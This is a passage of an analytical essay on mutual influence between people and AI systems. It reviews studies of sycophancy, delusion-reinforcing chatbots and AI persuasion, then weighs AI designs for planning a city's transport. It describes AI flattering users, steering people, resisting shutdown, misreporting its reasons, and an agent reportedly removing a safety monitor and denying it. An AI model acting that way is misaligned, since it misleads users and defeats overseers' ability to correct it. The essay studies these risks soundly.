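An agent that does combine influences may even score zero. Suppose Blue tosses a hidden coin each round, copies Red's lamp if it lands heads, and shows the opposite if it lands tails. In every round, Blue's lamp would have been different if Red's had been. But someone who sees only Red's lamp has only an even chance of guessing Blue's, so Blue's plasticity is zero. The same thing happens with people to a lesser degree. Maria's replies to her brother depend on what he has told her and on years of memories that no observer can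 see, so they may seem less responsive to him than they are.

Finally, the number of bits two agents exchange does not show whether they achieve anything good. Neighbours who turn up their stereos to annoy each other may influence each other as much as Ruth and Sam do, and two people planning a fraud could score just as highly.

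## What happens when people and AI systems influence each other

To find out whether influence does people any good, researchers have to study people who use real AI systems. They have run large studies of this kind since 2024, though none set out to test Loomer's ideas. In some, the system gave way too easily. In others, people and systems reinforced each other's mistakes, or a system changed people's minds while its own position stayed fixed.

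### Systems that agree too easily

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. It is hard to measure because users are often right, and a system should then agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that the system should have corrected or questioned. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim whose soundness they had already assessed. Another AI model graded the replies on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its grades matched those of the majority of human raters on 275 of the 299 examples checked.

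The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and the newest models date from early 2026. The lowest rate suggests that developers can almost eliminate sycophancy, at least on this test. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

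The AI company Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralizing. Disagreeing more often does not by itself make a system more responsive, since always contradicting people takes no more account of what they say than always agreeing with them.

Another way to test for sycophancy is to object to a model's answer and see whether the model changes it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

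Personal advice is harder to grade. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Random answers would give about the same figure, so it could reflect poor judgement rather than flattery. However, the models also endorsed people's actions considerably more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice, which suggests flattery.

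The same team had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of an AI system. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted the system more, rated its answers 9% higher and were keener to use it again. Everyone talked to one version or the other, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic version talking people out of their position.

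The sycophantic version also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Grace, who wrongly believes that her sister Nell cheated her, might much prefer such a system's company to Nell's. It would listen to the whole accusation without asking how Nell saw things, and Grace might be even less ready to talk when the phone rang on Sunday.

A sycophantic system is open to influence but has little identity of its own to maintain. People may not notice this lack because openness can be appealing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a consistent link between sycophancy and empathy, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users seldom notice sycophancy.

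Even an AI system's openness to influence may be shallow. If developers train a system to win approval, it may agree with each user in turn, while nothing they say changes its tendency to seek approval. Similarly, a courtier who praises whatever the king says may want the same promotion throughout.

### Training on approval

Developers train a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a reward signal scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes people's approval, and people like agreement, the model will learn to agree with them.

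The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

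OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launching the GPT‑4o update. Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but the small number of users who tried it liked it, and the company followed the users' judgement. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

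Users did influence this system, and OpenAI had good reasons for wanting them to. But a thumbs-up carries at most one bit of information. The company can learn from it that somebody liked an answer, but not why or what they did next.

Approval is also only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people compared answers and picked the one they preferred. In the dataset with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest ties. In a dataset that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is harmless.

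Unsound moral claims were an exception in one collection, where the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points, but in another it trailed by 2.3 points. How much flattery wins approval therefore seems to depend a good deal on whom developers ask and how they word the question.

AI models now do some of the scoring as well. The same team had an AI model write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small model on these rules and others on rules that favoured the opposite values. The copies trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference is small, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to produce one.

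A paragraph describing the user had a larger effect. When the researchers put one before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about someone else made little difference. Knowing someone well can help a person disagree with them usefully, as Maria did with her brother, but these models mostly became more deferential.

### Loops that amplify mistakes

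In sycophancy, the person shapes the answer and the system adds too little, but mutual influence can go wrong too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) describes experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

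The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". Another 50 people then did the task, giving their own answer to each set before seeing the network's. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they began seeing the network's answers. By the last block of trials, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad".

The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When a network cannot predict individual answers well, it can improve its score by guessing the more common one. To test this, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

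When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. People changed 33% of their answers when the network's answer differed from theirs, compared with 11% when another person's did.

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, one group of people influenced the network, and the network influenced a different group. They call this a feedback loop, but they did not retrain the network on responses from the people it had biased, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

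In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which people and chatbots kept responding to each other. They collected 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They found these people through media contacts and a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An AI model labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning an idea that is impossible or highly implausible.

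The team's statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For a person's next message, it has roughly this form:

log-odds of a delusion = baseline + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *z*₁ is what remains of the chatbot's earlier pushes, and *z*₂ is what remains of the person's own. The two *β*s measure how much each kind of push counts. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

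| | Strength (*β*) | Turns until half has faded | Average influence in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A person's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly vanished within a few turns. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also be delusional. So the chatbots were easily influenced at first but then became hard to change.

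This complicates the idea that a system needs only to keep its identity. The chatbots stayed consistent with something they should have dropped. The conversations seem to have lacked the contrast between new and old experience that Mesle wanted, because each side mostly added more of what the conversation already contained. Some chats began as fiction or role-play and turned into sincere belief, an outcome nobody had fixed in advance. That outcome was emergent but not good, and Loomer said little about how to recognise emergent harm.

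The two-way model fitted the messages much better than one that left out the chatbots' influence on people. This is evidence about timing, and only indirectly about causes. For instance, a week without sleep might make a person's messages steadily more delusional, and those messages might draw delusional replies. The researchers could not ethically run an experiment to rule this out. They also studied people whose chats had gone badly, so their figures don't measure how often this happens. Ten of the 19 people mostly used GPT-4o.

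### Changing minds from a fixed position

Some researchers have given AI systems a position to defend and measured how far people moved towards it. In the largest of these projects, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told 19 models which side to take on 707 political issues. They then had 76,977 British adults talk to the models for an average of about nine minutes. People's agreement with the assigned position rose by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

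Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, probably because in conversation it could answer the particular doubts people raised. Like the deer hunter, these systems could use what they learned, but nothing people said could change their purpose, which was to defend a given position. The unilateral power belonged at least partly to whoever had written that purpose into their instructions.

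People changed their views most when the models gave them a lot of information. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One set of instructions told the models to use deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens to people's experiences without judging them and may share some of their own. It worked less well than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as they could. But the models could only act out that kind of listening, because their instructions had already settled the conclusion, so Kopas's warning about the velvet glove applies to them. The result is therefore not good evidence against Loomer's claim that letting someone influence us is often our greatest influence on them.

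One-sided persuasion can also affect what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their names and email addresses. The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher in one study and 19.7 points higher in another than among people who had chatted to an AI model about something neutral.

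The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models were often getting people to act on views they already held, which is a milder influence than changing their minds. Both projects also paid participants, and many people would probably not spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot without being paid.

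Influence can run one way even when nobody is trying to persuade. Glickman and Sharot used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and showed them to people. Afterwards, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. Loomer's definition of unilateral power covers only intended effects, so it would not include this one.

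### When influence made people more accurate

The clearest improvement in these studies came from an algorithm that did not adjust to people. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points on their own to 13.5 points when they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct figure. In a longer follow-up with 50 other people, the error fell by 3.6 points. Participants had to answer before they saw the algorithm's figure, so they were learning to judge better, not just copying.

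The algorithm learned nothing from them because it was always right. One-way influence works well when the question has a correct answer and the stronger party knows it, as with the arsenic in the village well.

None of these experiments tested whether a person and an AI system do better when each can influence the other. Researchers could test this with tasks in which each has information the other lacks, comparing a system that never changes its answer, one that always adopts the person's answer, and one that changes its answer only when the person gives a good reason. If Loomer is right, people should do best with the third system, which the persuasion experiments did not include.

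### Systems far more capable than these

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model becomes 1.6 points more persuasive each time its training computation increases tenfold. If that trend held, a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as the leading models of the time would gain only about 3.2 points. This is weak reassurance, because two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points due to how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. Among models that developers had trained extensively for conversation, scale made no reliable difference. The trend also comes from chats of a few minutes, so it doesn't show what a system could do if it advised someone every day for years or found methods of persuasion that nobody has tried.

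Sycophancy tests have a different limit, because researchers can mark agreement as inappropriate only if they know the claim is unsound. If a system understood a subject far better than its graders, they often could not tell whether it had agreed with the user out of flattery or because the user was right. It might also defer to people on small matters while steering them on large ones, and still score very well.

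The people it steered might not notice. In the dot experiment, people also worked with an algorithm that consistently overstated how many dots were moving to the right. They thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally.

Most of these experiments also used systems that did not change between conversations, so what one person said had no effect on how the system treated the next. A system that kept learning from everyone could be much more open to correction than today's chatbots, or much better at getting its way. Hackenburg and colleagues built a small version of the second kind. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about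 9. The people in those conversations influenced the system only by making it better at persuading others.

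## Which conception should guide a very capable AI

The model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick persuasive replies could only argue about politics. Suppose instead that a city of a million people asks a far more capable AI to plan its transport for the next thirty years. The plan will affect Omar, who cleans a hospital at night and takes the 3 a.m. bus home. It will also affect the traders in the Canal Street market and the mayor, Diana, who wants part of it to open before the next election. The city could use any of four kinds of AI, which differ mainly in who can change what the AI is trying to do.

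### An AI with a settled aim

Suppose the designers built the AI to reduce the average journey time, and chose that aim before it had dealt with anyone in the city. It runs a tram line down Canal Street, which closes the market, and cancels the 3 a.m. bus, which carries eleven people. The average journey falls from 38 minutes to 29, but without the bus Omar has to walk for over an hour to get home.

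The AI may have interviewed every resident first, but it used Omar's answers only to predict how many people would use each line and who would protest, as a hunter uses a deer's movements. Nothing he said could have changed its aim, so Loomer's objection to a preconceived good applies even if the designers meant well.

A very capable AI poses a danger that Helen's village school did not. An AI that aims to keep journeys short has a reason to stop the city from changing its aim, since journeys would then be longer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, expects any capable AI to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*.

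Hinton doubts that people can dominate such an AI, so he wants developers to give it something like a mother's care for her baby. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In a later talk, reported in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones. His slides described an AI that wants humans to realize "their full but rather limited potential".

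Hinton's comparison is partly relational, because a baby's crying changes what its mother does and often what she cares about. His AI would probably notice that Omar was walking home in the rain. But a mother decides what is good for her baby, who cannot argue with her. Children grow up and do argue, as Leo did about crossing the road, and in time their mothers lose authority over them, whereas people in Hinton's comparison remain babies. A mother who had already decided that her child's potential was limited might not do very well on Loomer's test of helping others to grow.

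A columnist for TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Loomer had tried to avoid this, writing that replacing a masculine version of power with a feminine one would merely substitute "she" for "he" and leave power just as one-sided.

The same column quotes Hinton: "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". For a city, being unable to fire an AI is a reason to worry. Human mothers who neglect their babies have to answer to doctors and courts, which don't depend on the mother's instincts. Hinton doesn't rely on instincts alone either. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

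### An obedient AI

The city could instead use an AI that does whatever Diana, the mayor, tells it. If she asks for a tram through the districts where the election will be close, the AI plans an excellent one. If she asks who is likely to organize against the tram, it gives her a list. The AI has no purposes of its own, so by Loomer's definition the unilateral power belongs to Diana.

Without the AI, the mayor would have needed surveyors, clerks and drivers, and any of them could have objected, worked slowly or told a newspaper. She would have had to listen to them because she needed them. An AI that did all their work would leave her less open to influence than any mayor before her, even if her legal powers stayed the same.

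Plain obedience can also fail Diana, because an AI ordered to open the tram by May might skip the brake tests. OpenAI tries to avoid this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec keeps a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

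One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that follows the Spec may tell Diana that she is likely to regret skipping the tests and give her a chance to reconsider. It should not treat its forecast of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

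Omar gives this AI no instructions, so he has to rely on its boundaries and defaults. As Newsroom America summarizes it, the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people the work affects, which would cover his bus. But users can now override the Spec's principle on controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though users could apparently do much the same before.

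OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI whose "benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". Selling access to everyone helps prevent that when each person uses AI for their own work. It does little for Omar, because a city has only one transport plan and Diana commands the AI that writes it.

### An AI that learns what people want

An AI could also start out unsure what people want and learn it from them. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley developed a mathematical version of this called the assistance game. The AI and a person both aim to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The AI treats whatever the person says and does as evidence. If the person waits for a 3 a.m. bus in the snow, the AI concludes that they probably have no other way home.

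Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it thinks that closing the market has an even chance of being worth 60 points to the city and an even chance of costing it 40, where points stand for whatever residents value. If the AI simply closes the market, the expected result is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If it asks first, and residents know which case is true, they agree in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so the expected result is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. More generally, if *U* is the value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then:

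*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected result if people who know *U* decide, and the right side is the best the AI can expect if it decides alone.

This reason weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose it is 90% sure that closing the market is the good case. Acting alone is now worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. If residents choose wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, asking them is worth 54 − 58*e*, which is less than 50 if they are wrong more than about 7% of the time. When the AI thought the chances were even, asking was worth 30 − 50*e*, so ignoring residents was better only if they were wrong more than 40% of the time. An AI that knows much more than the people it serves, and knows that they make mistakes, may have little reason of this kind to defer to them.

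Researchers therefore also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown even when they think the people correcting them are wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues explained in 2015 why this is hard to build into an AI that maximizes a score. Such an AI has a reason to resist being switched off if that lowers its expected score, and a reason to get itself switched off if that raises it. If the designers make its expected score the same either way, it has no reason to resist but also no reason to keep the switch working.

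OpenAI's updated Model Spec explicitly requires corrigibility. Mowshowitz describes a new section that says the model must support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any evidence that it or its oversight has gone wrong. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

This AI is much more open to Omar than the first two are, and it doesn't assume it already knows what is good for him. But the basic theory treats people's wants as facts to discover. Everyone could leave its consultations wanting what they wanted before, which Loomer called external mutuality. A transport system also changes what people want, since people who grow up with trams tend to like them. An AI that aims to satisfy people's wants may find it easier to change the wants than to build the tram, unless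 its designers say which wants count.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani made a related proposal in 2017 that doesn't require guessing what people want. They suggested that robots should preserve and increase human empowerment, roughly the range of things people can reliably bring about. In the city, an AI might try to increase the number of places each resident can reach within 45 minutes. It would have a reason to keep Omar's bus whether he used it to get home or to go fishing, which fits Loomer's concern for other people's freedom. But as we saw with the formal measures, counting options doesn't measure how much people care about each one. It also doesn't resolve conflicts, such as when faster roads give drivers more options but leave children with nowhere to play. Omar also cannot persuade this AI that empowerment is the wrong aim.

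### An AI whose aims change

An AI built on Loomer's relational conception might begin with the first one's aim of shorter journeys. It shows residents a draft and tells them where it is unsure. Rosa, who sells fish in the market, replies that people come to Canal Street to spend time there, and that a fast tram would mostly take them past it. The AI had been counting every minute in the street as delay. It then asks residents which streets they would like to stay in longer, which many of them had never considered.

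Omar mentions that the only other people awake at three in the morning seem to be the men unloading fish. Rosa complains about what their vans cost her. The AI works out that one night tram could carry fish to the market in one car and hospital workers home in another. It also works out that a quiet street a block away would bear the weight better. The AI now aims for good places to stop as well as short journeys. Rosa, who had never thought about the 3 a.m. bus, now argues for keeping the service.

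The night tram is an emergent good. The AI contributes engineering knowledge and tells people what won't work, rather than just agreeing with them. On the functional reading, this meets most of Loomer's account of relational power. Whether the AI is enlarged too depends on whether it experiences anything.

Several groups have proposed something like this, though they mean different things by it. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) reviews more than 400 papers and defines bidirectional alignment as two connected processes, aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. Both sides can adjust without having a mutual relationship in Loomer's sense. For example, engineers could tune the AI to residents' wishes while residents take a course on how to use it, and neither side would have to respond to the other's response. "Aligning humans to AI" could mean either helping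 residents understand the AI well enough to criticize it or getting them used to what it does.

Softmax, a company Emmett Shear co-founded, goes further. Its *scaling alignment* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share an interest in keeping the organism alive. Softmax trains groups of simple agents in game-like worlds. It hopes that successful groups will become larger agents, which can then learn to align with each other, until some can align organically with people.

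Softmax argues that control works until the rules or the person in charge is wrong. The smarter the subordinate, the more likely it is that its own judgment is better, so control works worst when people need it most. This is a good objection to an AI that obeys Diana, but a less convincing argument that a smarter AI will align itself. Intelligence would help an AI find its place in a group, but it would also help it exploit the group.

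The cells in a body also share nearly all their genes, and most can reproduce those genes only through the body, so evolution has strongly favoured cooperation. An AI and the people of a city have no such tie. Even bodies need more than cooperation. Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and accepted that an immune system is needed to deal with cells that stop cooperating. A body also routinely sacrifices cells, which recalls Frankenberry's warning about totalitarian societies that called themselves organic wholes.

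The theological paper *Co‑Intelligence and the Ethics of Alignment*, which describes alignment as mutual transformation, pays more attention to justice. Its InterSapience Project draws on several religious traditions for practices of humility, dialogue and "structural justice", and recommends governance through transparency, accountability under a covenant and inclusive deliberation. A covenant fits Loomer's account because it binds both sides. But if one side is far stronger, a third party must be able to hold that side to its promises.

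| | Can Omar change the plan? | Can Omar change what the plan is for? | What happens if the city tells the AI to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled aim | Only if that helps reach the target | No | It has a reason to resist |
| Obedient | If Diana allows it | If Diana allows it | It stops if Diana agrees |
| Learns wants | Yes, by showing what he needs | Only by revealing what he already wants | It stops if it is unsure enough, or corrigible |
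| Changes its aims | Yes | Yes | That depends on what it now aims at |

The relational AI gives Omar the most influence, but its last entry is no more reassuring than the others.

### What a much stronger partner could do

A far more capable AI could decide what emerges. It might predict that residents who hear about flooding before cost will choose an elevated line, and mention flooding first for that reason. It might have introduced Omar to Rosa so that they would propose a night tram, and they would go home believing they had thought of it together. The AI could steer people without lying to them, and even without intending to, since it has to mention something first.

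The city can test for some of this by asking several separate groups of residents to plan the same street, with the topics in a different order for each group and a different company's AI for some of them. If the plan depends mainly on the order or on the AI, the residents are contributing less than they think. But a sufficiently capable AI could lead every group to the same plan, and their agreement would then look like evidence for the plan.

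Steering is a problem for the other designs too. Diana's obedient AI can influence what she asks for by what it tells her. But the relational design makes steering harder to notice, because everyone expects people to change their minds.

Openness also exposes an AI to people with bad intentions. A developer who owns land by the docks might invent 20,000 residents who want a tram there, or real residents might demand that no tram stop in a neighbourhood where immigrants live. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, along with harmful instructions and the model's own failures. An AI that changed its aims to suit whoever talked to it most would be very easy to manipulate.

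A defender of relational power can answer that the AI should be more like Maria than like soft wax. It can listen to the developer and then reject what he wants. The city can help by checking that residents exist and by requiring the AI to explain why a comment changed its aims. These checks work better against invented residents than against prejudiced real ones, who will have reasons to offer and may be in the majority. So the city also needs some limits that no conversation can change, such as a rule that every district gets regular service.

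The number of people causes a different difficulty. Loomer thought that being present to someone means sensing them as a particular person and letting them be free. He warned against treating people as stereotypes, or as groups without their own histories. The AI could talk to all one million residents at once and remember Omar's life better than Diana ever would. But it still has to produce one plan, in which Omar may count only as one of 4,000 night workers.

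Information theory puts a rough limit on how much each person can contribute. If the plan settles 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it holds at most 1,000 bits. If a million people have independent views, the plan can reflect on average no more than a thousandth of a bit from each of them, however well the AI listens. If a single plan covered several billion people, each person's share would be thousands of times smaller.

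No human mayor could do better with one plan for everyone, but the city could make more decisions locally. If each of a thousand neighbourhoods of a thousand people settled 1,000 questions of its own, the limit would rise to one bit per person. The AI could also introduce residents to each other and then leave them to talk. It should not encourage Omar to think that it knows him and will therefore look after him in the citywide plan, because he would then trust it more than his influence on the plan justifies.

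Changing aims are also hard to verify. Engineers can check whether journeys have become shorter, but they cannot test an AI in March for an aim it will acquire in June. Any bad aim could be defended as having "emerged". Loomer, writing about messiahs, accepted that a response to people's needs may differ from what they want and even from what they think they need. A transport AI could use the same reasoning to justify any plan that residents hated.

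The city could slow the changes down by having the AI propose a new aim in public, list the comments that led to it, and keep the old aim until residents and outside engineers had examined the new one. This would preserve much of what was good about the conversation with Rosa, since the residents could still come to want something new. But the AI might give a false account of its reasons, and if it is far more capable than the engineers, they might not find out. Its real aims might also have changed before it announced anything. The reply therefore only partly succeeds, and it works best if the AI's proposals can change while its permission to act stays fixed.

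Finally, urgent danger may leave no time for dialogue. If a fire starts in a tram tunnel, the AI should stop every tram immediately, without asking anyone. As with Leo's mother, this need not end a mutual relationship if people can object afterwards. The city can agree beforehand which dangers count, how long the AI may act alone, and who reviews what it did. People should also decide when the emergency is over, because an AI that could extend its own emergency powers would have little need to consult them.

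### The case for a limited tool

Many of these difficulties disappear if the AI doesn't have a relationship with the city. Suppose the council buys a planning program and enters its goals, budget and limits. The program returns twenty plans, each with its expected effects on different groups of residents, and then stops. It keeps no aims or memories between uses, never talks to residents, and cannot run a tram or sign a contract.

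Such a program is much easier to test. Engineers can give it old problems whose results they know, change one input at a time, and compare its plans with another program's. It cannot spend ten years learning how to persuade Omar. If it fails, the council can replace it without anyone losing an adviser they depend on.

Loomer's criticism of unilateral power barely applies to a tool of this kind, which is more like a slide rule than a tyrant. The people who set its goals can still practise relational power with each other. For example, Rosa can tell a councillor about Canal Street, and what the councillor hears may change her.

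Perhaps the best reason for the tool is that residents who bring their disagreements to an endlessly patient AI may stop bringing them to each other. Rosa and Omar, for example, would get their night tram without ever meeting. If a program leaves the listening to people, they have a reason to keep practising it. On this view, someone who admires relational power should want AI to have as little power of any kind as possible.

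The tool has weaknesses, mostly because it is narrow. It answers only what the council asks, so if the council never asks about three in the morning, Omar may lose his bus again. It can also influence people without acting, since the council will choose from its twenty plans and may not be able to tell whether a better one is missing. And a city that benefits from the plans will be tempted to let the program adjust the timetables, then run the signals, then handle complaints, until it is no longer a limited tool.

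The council can deal with the first weakness by holding public meetings before it sets the goals, as Hoo's organizers did with the clinic. It can reduce the second by using several programs and letting residents submit their own plans. Dealing with the third takes self-restraint, which would be much harder if neighbouring cities gave their AIs more to do and got better trams.

For decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as closing the market or running signals in a tunnel, the tool's predictability seems worth more than the relational AI's openness. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix, as with bus stops and benches, the city has much more to gain from an AI that lets residents change its mind. The city can try a bench in one place for a month and then move it.

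### Correction that people can enforce

Whichever AI the city uses, someone has to be able to overrule it when it disagrees. An AI that changes its aims because Rosa convinced it is like Marcus, the master who listened to Philo, because its openness depends on its own willingness to listen. Corrigibility can have the same weakness. If an AI accepts correction only because training made it willing, people are relying on that training to have worked. Hinton's maternal AI also relies on a disposition.

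Correction is enforceable if it works even when the AI is unwilling. For the city, that might require at least the following:

- Human operators can run the trams and signals without the AI, and practise doing so regularly.
- An independent office keeps records that the AI cannot alter, and can suspend its plans.
- Another system is ready to replace the AI.
- Omar can take his complaint to a tribunal that can restore the night bus, whatever the AI or Diana thinks.

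The AI must not be able to remove any of these, because any that it can remove depend on its cooperation. Constantin reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied removing it.

Diana should not control all of these checks either. If only she can switch the AI off, she can threaten to whenever it proposes something that would lose her votes, and the city will effectively have an obedient AI again. Dividing the checks between the council, the courts and an elected board would make that harder. It might also slow correction, so each body should be able to order a temporary halt on its own, but restarting the AI should require the others' agreement.

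Loomer might have found all this too suspicious. He wrote that people who fear committing themselves to something they cannot control strengthen the forces behind unilateral power. That warning may be sound for a marriage, and he also applied it to God. But his hope that unequal partners could enrich each other assumed that they depended on each other. A very capable AI might not need the city, and might be able to copy itself elsewhere. Residents who refused to trust it without checks would not be showing the smallness that Loomer criticized.

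The checks don't have to spoil the relationship either. Omar may speak more freely to an AI that cannot ignore a ruling about his bus, just as the maid may when she has a tribunal.

The checks could still fail if an AI far more capable than the operators talked them out of using the manual controls, or made the city so dependent on it that nobody dared to use them. If tests suggest this could happen, the city does not have enforceable correction, however well the AI has behaved so far. The city should then take the AI off the signals and the contracts, and limit it to drafting plans that people can understand well enough to reject.
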